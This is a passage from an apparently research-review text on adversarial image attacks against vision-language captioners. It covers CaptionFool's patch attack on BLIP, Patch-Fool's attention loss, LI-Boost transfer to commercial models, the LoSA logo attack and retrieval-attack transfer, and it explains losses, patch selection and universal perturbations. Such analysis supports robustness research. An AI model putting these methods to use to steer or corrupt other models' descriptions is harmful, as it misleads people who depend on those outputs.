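A good BRISQUE score also did not prevent models from detecting the manipulation. When asked whether a picture had been manipulated, GPT-5 flagged 82% of PSI's pictures, 93% of AdvDiffVLM's and none of the unaltered photographs. Responses from the models that Yao and colleagues tested often mentioned implausible relationships between objects, mismatched perspective and distorted shapes, which BRISQUE is not designed to measure.

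## A patch attack on vision transformers moved to captioning

A patch attack changes a few small squares of a picture as strongly as it needs to and leaves the rest untouched, whereas a diffusion attack can repaint most of the picture but has to keep it looking like a photograph. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, March 2026) adapted Patch-Fool, a patch attack on classifiers, to the captioner BLIP. With seven squares changed, about 1.2% of the picture, BLIP's captions contained a word of Parekh's choice about 94% of the time. The same changes worked on nearly any photograph. Parekh didn't measure how the altered pictures look, but the squares are probably easy to see.

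### How Patch-Fool attacks a classifier

A vision transformer, such as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, cuts a picture into a grid of patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels each. It works with one vector for each patch and a summary vector, the class token. In each layer, every vector takes in a weighted average of information from all the vectors. The weights are known as attention, and each layer has several parallel sets of them, called heads. Let $a_j^{(l,h,i)}$ be the weight that vector $i$ gives to patch $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The total attention that patch $j$ receives in that layer is

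$$s_j^{(l)} = \sum_{h,i} a_j^{(l,h,i)}.$$

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, attack the patch $p$ with the highest total in the fifth layer. In later layers each vector has mixed in so much from other patches that it no longer represents one place in the picture. The attack then adjusts the pixels of that patch, with no limit on how far they may move, to raise

$$J = J_{CE} + \alpha \sum_l s_p^{(l)},$$

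where $J_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy of the correct label and $\alpha$ is a small weight. The second term draws more attention to the altered patch, which spreads its influence to the rest of the picture.

The two terms can pull the pixels in opposite directions. If the attention gradient $g_l$ of some layer works against the label gradient $g$, Patch-Fool removes the conflicting part:

$$g_l \leftarrow g_l - \frac{\langle g_l, g\rangle}{\|g\|^2}\, g.$$

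On DeiT-S, a small vision transformer that divides a picture into 196 patches, altering a single patch lowered accuracy from about 80% to 6.3%. Choosing the patch at random worked almost as well, lowering accuracy to 7.4%. Limiting the size of the change weakened the attack far more. When Fu and colleagues let each colour value change by at most 8 out of 255, accuracy stayed at 66.8%, and even with a limit of 128 it was 14.5%.

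### From one label to a caption, and from one photograph to many

Parekh replaced the label's cross-entropy with the word-by-word cross-entropy of a target caption $c$, such as "a picture of a balloon". This is essentially the log-probability loss of Show-and-Fool. Parekh also optimised one perturbation $\delta$ over a set $X$ of photographs instead of a new one for each:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} -\log P(c \mid x + M \odot \delta).$$

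The mask $M$ is 1 in the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere. The attack lists the patches that receive the most attention in each photograph, then chooses the positions that appear on the most lists. It therefore alters the same positions in every photograph.

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that works on many pictures. The attacker computes it once and adds it to each new picture. The attacker can't tailor it to the details of a particular picture, so it usually has to be stronger than a change made for one picture.

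The target caption is easier to produce than it looks. BLIP's standard captioning code starts every caption with the prompt "a picture of" and omits those words from the output. If Parekh used that code unchanged, the decoder only had to add "a" and the target word. The task would then be much like that of Bhattad and colleagues, whose attack changed the second word of a caption to "dog".

*CaptionFool* also keeps the attention term, but it combines the two gradients in a weighted average without removing conflicts between them. When Fu and colleagues attacked one patch of DeiT-B, a larger transformer, adding the two terms without removing conflicts lowered accuracy only to 63.5%. Accuracy fell to 22.1% without the attention term and to 19.0% when they kept the term and removed conflicts. With four patches, adding the terms directly did almost no harm to the attack. The attention term may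 therefore have weakened the captioning attack, particularly with few patches, but Parekh reports no run without it.

However, attention may matter more for captions than for labels. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) made small changes to whole pictures to push a transformer's attention away from its usual pattern. Against classification, this attack succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with about 97% for an attack that disturbed the transformer's output features. Against BLIP-2 captions, the attention attack was stronger, lowering CIDEr from 1.291 to 0.079, while the feature attack lowered it to 0.194. Silva and colleagues suggest that captions depend more than labels on how the parts of a picture relate to each other. Their attack scatters attention rather than drawing it to chosen patches, so the result supports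 Parekh's attention term only indirectly.

### How often the chosen word appeared

Parekh built each perturbation from about 20 Flickr photographs, tuned the settings on 50 others, and tested it on 50 MSCOCO photographs. The target words included everyday nouns, a few rarer words and a range of insults. These are the average success rates, recomputed from the results for single words:

| Target words | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
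|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inoffensive words | 46% | 83% | 94% |
| 11 offensive words | 45% | 86% | 93% |
| 6 offensive slang terms | 34% | 76% | 95% |

Parekh reports rates of 94% to 96% for seven patches. The paper's averages don't always match its rows, and for three patches they are up to 15 percentage points too high. Each word's rate is based on 50 photographs, which gives a standard error of about 3 points near 94%, so most of the differences between words at seven patches could be due to chance.

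The paper never defines success. It describes the attack as generating "arbitrary target captions", but in one example with three patches, the target was "a picture of a bottle" and the resulting caption was "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". An attack therefore seems to count as successful if the target word appears anywhere in the caption. In that example the patches apparently acted like an extra object in the scene, and the rest of the caption may still have been true. Parekh reports no caption scores that would show how much of the original description remained.

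Some matches may also be accidental, but these can't explain much of the result. Parekh says that the inoffensive words don't occur in MSCOCO's training captions, but "cake" and "bottle" are two of MSCOCO's object categories, and BLIP would write them for some unaltered photographs. However, "embonpoint", an old word for plumpness, appeared in 94% of captions when the attack used seven patches, and BLIP is unlikely to have written it by chance.

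The criterion is lenient for a targeted attack but much stricter than counting any change in the text. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) used a shared signal to alter photographs by at most 16 out of 255. This changed 66.4% of the answers from four vision-language models, but under 1% of the answers contained anything related to the target.

### A few strong patches or a weak change everywhere

BLIP divides its 384 by 384 pixel input into 576 patches, in a 24 by 24 grid. The paper's figure of 577 probably includes the class token. Seven patches contain 1,792 pixels, or 5,376 colour values, each of which can change independently. This search space is small compared with the 442,368 values of the whole picture, but far larger than the 192 settings of AdvCF's colour curves.

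Most other shared perturbations for captioners change every pixel a little. In *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) attacked BLIP directly with a limit of 12 out of 255 per pixel and lowered CIDEr from 133.3 to 82.4, a 38% drop. (These scores are on a scale 100 times larger than the one used above.) They also tested limits from 4 to 16 on image-text retrieval and found 4 much less effective. They argue that a single pattern that faint can't work on varied pictures. Silva and colleagues made a separate change for every photograph and caused a 94% drop on BLIP-2 with a limit of 8, although their attack used no part of the decoder. The models and losses differ, but the gap fits the idea that sharing a perturbation makes an attack harder.

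A shared perturbation is also weaker when the attacker has no access to the victim model. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the same limit of 12 but built its perturbations on other models, called surrogates, and lowered BLIP's CIDEr by at most 19%. Using more surrogates can make up for this. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), a perturbation built on one CLIP encoder lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr by 19%, and one that drew on 64 encoders lowered it by 64%.

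Making the model produce a chosen caption was harder than ruining its caption. When Huang, Erfani and colleagues aimed their perturbations at ten target sentences, using the same 64 encoders, BLIP-2's captions scored an average BLEU-4 of only 15.2 out of 100 against the target. *CaptionFool* looks far more successful, but Parekh had full access to the victim model, needed only one word and could make stronger changes. No experiment separates the effects of these three advantages. Patch-Fool's results on classifiers suggest that the stronger changes account for a good part of the difference.

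Concentrating the changes also seems to help. A second version of *CaptionFool* could alter pixels anywhere in the picture. It needed 50,000 pixels, about a third of the picture, to reach an average of 95% on six words. That is 28 times as many pixels as seven patches contain. When Fu and colleagues attacked one photograph at a time, spreading the pixels out did not weaken the attack. With 0.5% of the pixels altered, DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 7.9% if the pixels were all in one patch and 3.6% if they could be anywhere.

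The contrast may arise because the perturbation is shared across photographs. If every pixel in a patch changes strongly, the transformer receives nearly the same patch each time. If only a third of the pixels change, the patch still contains much of the original photograph, so the perturbation has to work with different content each time. However, Parekh used different settings for the two versions, which could account for some of the gap.

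The new loss clearly can steer a caption when the attack fully controls even a small area of the image. It isn't clear how much the optimisation adds for ordinary nouns, because a small photograph of a balloon pasted over the same area might also put "balloon" into the caption, and Parekh reports no such test. The attack also succeeded 94% of the time for words like "eschew", which have no obvious object to paste, so it must be doing something more in those cases.

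The attack needs gradients through both the encoder and the decoder. The study tested it only on BLIP, so the results don't show whether the same patches would fool a captioner with a different encoder.

### Whether seven patches are hard to see

Parekh argues that restricting the attack to a few patches helps "maintain visual imperceptibility", but small patches can still be conspicuous. In a picture 12 centimetres wide, each patch would be a square with 5-millimetre sides, and coloured noise that size is easy to spot against a sky or a face.

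The algorithm clamps the perturbation to "required limits", but the paper doesn't give them. The learning rate of 0.8 suggests that they are wide, because the optimiser, Adam, changes each value by about 0.8 in its first step. That is most of the range if colours run from 0 to 1, and about a fifth of it on the wider scale that BLIP uses internally. A limit such as 12 out of 255 would be only 0.047 on the 0-to-1 scale.

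The change to seven patches may not be small in total distortion. If the patches' colour values typically move by half the range, the $L_2$ distortion is $0.5\sqrt{5376} \approx 37$. Moving every value in the whole picture by 12 out of 255 gives $0.047\sqrt{442368} \approx 31$, but a viewer might miss this change because it is spread across the picture instead of concentrated in seven squares.

The study includes sample pictures but no image-quality scores or human ratings. Common scores might be misleading here. SSIM is an average over small windows, usually 11 by 11 pixels, and seven separate patches affect only about 3% of them. Even if all of those windows scored zero, the picture's SSIM would be about 0.97, far above the 0.65 to 0.72 of the diffusion attacks on captioners. Scoring the worst region or asking people whether they notice anything odd would be more informative.

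Fu and colleagues compare a noisy patch to damage from a faulty camera sensor. A faulty sensor might explain one noisy square, but it less easily explains seven in the same positions across many photographs. Under the rules that Gilmer and colleagues distinguish, the attack is usually content-preserving but almost certainly not indistinguishable from the original. Whether it is non-suspicious depends on how closely people inspect the images.

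Limiting the strength of each patch would make it less visible but would also weaken the attack. On DeiT-S, with a limit of 16 out of 255, Fu and colleagues needed four patches to lower accuracy to 7.3%, about what one unlimited patch achieved. An attack on a captioner might also make up for weaker patches by covering more of the image. Parekh varied the number of patches but not the limit on their strength, so the study doesn't show how faint the seven patches could be before the chosen word disappeared from the caption.

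## Classifier attack images shown unchanged to vision-language models

Parekh replaced Patch-Fool's label loss with a caption loss before attacking BLIP. An attacker can also keep the label loss and show a captioner images made to fool a classifier. In the 2018 control experiment, at most 34.5% of the captions for such images contained the chosen word. In a recent test on commercial models, the strongest attack seriously changed up to 84.3% of captions. The two figures measure different things, because the recent attack only had to make the caption wrong. Making a caption wrong doesn't seem to require a caption loss. Making it describe chosen content is harder. A recent attack that sometimes did so used a classification loss that already resembles a caption loss.

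### Photographs altered to fool ResNet-50

In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Liu and Wang (2025) altered ImageNet photographs so that the classifier ResNet-50 would mislabel them, changing no colour value by more than 16 out of 255. They then had six commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast) caption 1,000 of the altered photographs.

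They started from four published attacks. MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. BSR cuts the photograph into blocks, shuffles and rotates them, and averages the gradient over 20 such copies. BPA changes how gradients travel back through the network. ILA takes an existing adversarial image and pushes its hidden-layer features further in the direction the attack has already moved them.

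LI-Boost, their addition to these attacks, addresses a weakness they found in the pixel changes. If the changes shift by a few pixels while the photograph stays in place, they often stop fooling even ResNet-50. At each step, LI-Boost therefore draws 30 random shifts of up to six pixels and averages the gradients. It looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[J(x + \Gamma_{ij}(\delta),\, y)\big],$$

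where $\Gamma_{ij}$ moves the change $\delta$ by $i$ pixels horizontally and $j$ vertically. $J$ is still a loss for the label $y$, and nothing in the formula refers to captions.

GPT-4o compared each model's caption for the altered photograph with the same model's caption for the clean one and gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 8 or more means the main objects and actions still match. Liu and Wang counted any lower score as a successful attack, so one wrong object was enough.

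The table gives average success rates. The nine classifiers include ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack | Nine classifiers | Six commercial models, one-word label | Six commercial models, caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILA | 32.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 35.6% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| ILA with LI-Boost | 44.4% | 36.5% | 39.6% |
| MI-FGSM with LI-Boost | 47.8% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| BPA | 69.7% | 51.7% | 60.3% |
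| BPA with LI-Boost | 76.5% | 56.5% | 68.4% |
| BSR | 83.7% | 59.9% | 66.4% |
| BSR with LI-Boost | 91.0% | 67.0% | 76.0% |

BSR with LI-Boost did best, with caption success rates from 62.3% on Gemini to 84.3% on Grok. Plain ILA reached only 16.9% on Gemini and 29.5% on Grok.

Liu and Wang don't report how often the judge would give a low score to two captions of the same clean photograph. A model may describe a picture differently each time, so some successes are probably accidental. The weak attacks give a rough upper bound on that share. ILA had the same pixel limit as the others, so accidental differences and ordinary noise together can hardly account for more than about 30% of the captions on Grok. The remaining successes, more than 50 percentage points, must come from the stronger attack.

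### Labels and captions fail together

Liu and Wang also asked the commercial models to name the main object in one word. For seven of the eight attacks, the success rate on captions was at least as high as on labels. The attacks therefore lost almost no effectiveness in going from labels to captions, although the comparison favours captions a little because naming a wrong action or a second wrong object also counts as an error. ImageNet photographs also usually show one main object, so a caption that misidentifies it has little other content that could be correct, and a busy street scene would be a harder test.

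An attack's success on ordinary classifiers predicts its success on captions quite well. The eight attacks rank in the same order on both measures, apart from two swaps between neighbours. The main obstacle seems to be the unfamiliar model, as it was for AdvDiffuser, rather than the new task.

In their 2018 experiment, Chen and colleagues counted only captions that contained the chosen word or a more general one, so their images may have spoiled many more captions than they counted.

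Liu and Wang give no image-quality scores. Norm-bounded attacks with the same limit scored badly on BRISQUE in Guo and colleagues' comparison, so the noise in Liu and Wang's images is probably visible. In one of their examples, Grok described a golden throne as a colourful, iridescent glass-like box with a golden panther on top. Grok may have been correctly describing the noise when it called the box iridescent.

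### One encoder for two tasks

For many open captioners there is a simple reason why an attack on a classifier should reach the caption. They take their image encoder from a CLIP-type model, and CLIP can classify pictures by itself. It writes a sentence $p_k$ such as "a photo of a horse" for each label $k$, compares the sentence's features $g(p_k)$ with the picture's features $f(x)$, and picks the label with the highest score

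$$s_k(x) = f(x)^\top g(p_k).$$

A captioner that shares the classifier's encoder computes the same features from a picture and passes them to its decoder. If an altered picture produces the wrong features, the decoder has to write its caption from them, whichever task the attacker targeted.

The overlap is partial because CLIP computes its label scores from the summary vector, not the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues found that the patch vectors were the better target in LLaVA.

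Silva and colleagues provide the clearest test of the shared encoder, because the version of BLIP-2 they tested uses the CLIP encoder they attacked. Their attack lowered CIDEr by 94%. They also tried two attacks designed for image-text retrieval, the task of finding the caption that fits a picture or the picture that fits a caption. With the same encoder and pixel limit, SGA lowered CIDEr by only 32% and Co-Attack by 24%. Attacking a shared encoder can therefore damage captions, but the amount of damage still depends heavily on the loss. Some of the gap may come from computation, since Silva and colleagues ran their own attack for 250 steps, while SGA normally takes ten, and they don't specify how many steps they gave it.

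Liu and Wang attacked a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, so the shared encoder can't directly explain the results on commercial models. Separately trained networks must respond to some of the same patterns. The images from BSR with LI-Boost also fooled two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 70.6% of the time and Swin 90.6% of the time, though transformers are built quite differently from ResNet-50.

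### Adding a logo to change the caption

An attack can spoil a caption by making it wrong in any way, or steer it to contain what the attacker chose. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested steering in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* with an attack called LoSA. It pastes a company logo onto a photograph and adjusts the logo until a CLIP model gives the picture a chosen label. Each scene has one picture in visible light and one in infrared, and the same logo design has to work in both.

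LoSA keeps the logo's outline and adjusts 20 numbers: three for its position and size, nine for the layout of colours inside the outline, two for how the colours mix, and six for the two colours themselves. A swarm of 20 candidates searches for up to 200 rounds. The search needs CLIP's label scores but no gradients. In each picture it tries to raise the margin

$$\Delta = \frac{s_t - s_r}{\sigma},$$

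where $s_t$ is the score of the target label, $s_r$ that of its strongest rival and $\sigma$ the spread of all the scores. This is a classification loss, but each score measures how well the picture fits a short sentence. Caption losses based on CLIP reward nearly the same thing, so LoSA is a weak test of what happens without a caption loss.

On CLIP itself, LoSA produced the target label in both pictures for 29% to 90% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues then showed the altered pictures to six captioners without further optimisation. Four of these use the same CLIP encoder as the main classification experiments, and two use EVA-CLIP. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the captions, and the table gives caption quality from 0 to 100. (The paper prints 57.58 for LLaVA-1.5 on clean infrared pictures, but the drops it lists imply 67.58.)

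| Captioner (encoder) | Visible: clean | Random patch | LoSA | Infrared: clean | Random patch | LoSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP) | 76.9 | 74.8 | 62.7 | 67.6 | 65.6 | 51.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (CLIP) | 84.7 | 77.5 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 60.7 |
| OpenFlamingo (CLIP) | 73.7 | 65.8 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L (CLIP) | 82.6 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| BLIP-2 Flan-T5-XL (EVA-CLIP) | 84.7 | 77.9 | 76.8 | 74.8 | 69.4 | 61.9 |
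| InstructBLIP (EVA-CLIP) | 80.3 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 75.2 | 63.3 | 52.1 |

In visible light, LoSA lowered caption quality by 11.3 points on average, but a random patch lowered it by 6.7. More than half of the damage could therefore come from simply having a patch in the picture. In infrared, LoSA lowered quality by 14.8 points and a random patch by 4.2, so the optimisation contributed much more.

The results support the shared-encoder explanation only weakly. In visible light, LoSA did 5.9 points more damage than a random patch on the four captioners with the CLIP encoder and 2.0 points more on the two with EVA-CLIP. In infrared, the figures were 11.2 and 9.4. But results varied widely among the captioners with the CLIP encoder. LoSA beat the random patch by 12 points on LLaVA-1.5 and by less than half a point on one version of BLIP-2, though both use the encoder that it attacked. The damage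 evidently also depends on how the captioner uses the encoder's features.

### How often the target appeared

On average across the six captioners, 29.86% of captions for visible-light pictures and 41.11% of captions for infrared pictures named the target as an object in the scene. The judge had to distinguish objects from printed motifs, so "a man beside a horse" should count but "a man with a horse on his shirt" shouldn't. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to identify objects, 23.36% of answers for visible-light pictures and 47.26% of answers for infrared pictures named the target. The attack may work better on infrared pictures because they contain less detail that competes with the logo.

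Accuracy on general questions about the pictures fell by less than five percentage points on average, in visible light and in infrared. An attack can therefore put a false object into a caption while leaving the model's other answers mostly intact. LI-Boost, by contrast, ruins the description without controlling what replaces it.

The logos make the steering results harder to interpret. In the paper's examples, Ferrari's horse goes with the target "horse" and Evernote's elephant with "elephant", so a captioner that mentions a horse may simply have recognised the one in the logo. In an ablation on CLIP, the full attack produced the target in both pictures for 71.2% of the pairs. Without the colour layout, the logo should be a silhouette in one flat colour by the paper's formulas, but the attack still produced the target in both pictures for 50.4%. The paper reports no caption results for the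 original logos pasted on without optimisation. Those results would show how much of the 29.86% and 41.11% is due to the attack.

People rated LoSA's logos as more natural than the patches from three rival attacks. All of these attacks leave a visible patch, so the ratings are only weak evidence that the logos look natural.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes an attack designed for several tasks. In its examples, a single altered image makes the model replace one object with another that the attacker chose, both in captions and when locating, categorising or detecting objects. The paper attributes this to the tasks sharing a representation of objects. If that is right, steering the model's output depends less on using a captioning loss than on using a loss that targets the object itself.

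A loss based on image features can steer models more reliably than LoSA did. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the two norm-bounded attacks, M-Attack and FOA, steered GPT-5 about three-quarters of the time. That is close to the 80.4% rate for BSR with LI-Boost, which merely spoiled GPT-5.2's captions, though the models and criteria differ.

### Images made for retrieval

Image-text retrieval lies between classification and captioning because the model handles whole sentences but only has to match them with pictures. An attack on retrieval typically lowers the similarity between a picture's features and those of its captions.

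Liu, Zhou and He (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models*, built attack images on the model ALBEF and had BLIP caption them. Their attack, LSSA, shuffles the pieces of one region of the picture in 20 ways and averages the gradients. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, compared nine attacks in the same way, including their own, RAO. Both studies changed each colour value by at most 2 out of 255. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) used a limit of 12, but its attack, HRA, adds the same change to every photograph.

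| BLIP's captions on MSCOCO | CIDEr | SPICE | METEOR | ROUGE | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, LSSA study | 133.3 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 39.7 |
| Co-Attack | 125.5 | 22.8 | 29.8 | 58.4 | 37.4 |
| SGA | 116.0 | 21.4 | 28.4 | 56.3 | 34.8 |
| LSSA | 108.7 | 20.0 | 27.0 | 54.9 | 33.8 |
| Clean, HRA study | 131.4 | 23.5 | 30.7 | 59.6 | 39.3 |
| HRA, built on ALBEF | 108.2 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 54.6 | 32.7 |
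| HRA, built on CLIP | 106.6 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 54.3 | 32.4 |
| Clean, RAO study | 133.0 | 23.5 | 30.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 |
| SADCA | 104.3 | 19.3 | 26.6 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| RAO | 104.6 | 19.5 | 26.5 | 53.9 | 30.8 |

LSSA lowers CIDEr by 18%, and the strongest of these attacks lowers it by 22%. Papers describe losses of this size differently. The HRA study finds "notably reduced transferability" from retrieval to captioning, while *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026), which introduced SADCA, calls the transfer between tasks "strong".

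According to the HRA study, retrieval relies on the overall similarity between a picture and a text, whereas captioning needs fine detail, so an attack on one may miss what the other uses. Silva and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the two retrieval attacks did limited damage even with the captioner's own encoder.

The effect is weaker partly because the task has changed and partly because these attacks also replace a word in each text, whereas a captioner receives no text. Much of HRA's success came from the text change. When images built on CLIP were tested on ALBEF's search for captions, the success rate was 41.0% with the text change and 20.3% without it.

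Shen and colleagues' comparison also suggests that, beyond some point, stronger retrieval attacks don't damage captions more. With images made using ALBEF, SADCA caused retrieval to fail 55.6% of the time on three other models, and RAO 71.1%, but their CIDEr scores on BLIP differ by only 0.3. Both retrieval rates also depend on changes to the text, so the difference in strength between the two attacks' images may be smaller than the rates suggest.

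### Language models as judges

Language-model judges scored the captions in the LI-Boost and LoSA results, while the retrieval studies use the standard caption scores. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the classifier attack images or those from the retrieval studies harm captions more.

A judge's success rate can be high when CIDEr would fall only moderately. In the invented example of the red bus, calling the bus a truck lowered CIDEr by 45%. Liu and Wang's judge should give that caption 5 to 7 out of 10, which counts as a full success. If 76% of captions contained one such error and the rest stayed the same, CIDEr would fall by about 34%. It would fall much further if the captions described something else entirely, so a 76% success rate is compatible with a wide range of damage. A harmless rewording can also lower CIDEr, but a judge shouldn't count it as a success.

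The two judges' scores aren't comparable either. Liu and Wang had GPT-4o compare two captions from the same model, then turned its scores into successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues averaged quality scores from GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither study reports checking the judge's caption scores against human ratings. GPT-4o was also one of the models under attack.

Liu and Wang couldn't have used CIDEr because their photographs came from ImageNet, which has labels but no human captions. If researchers ran the ResNet-50 attacks on MSCOCO photographs, they could evaluate the same captions by CIDEr, by the share that contain invented objects, and by a judge's verdict.
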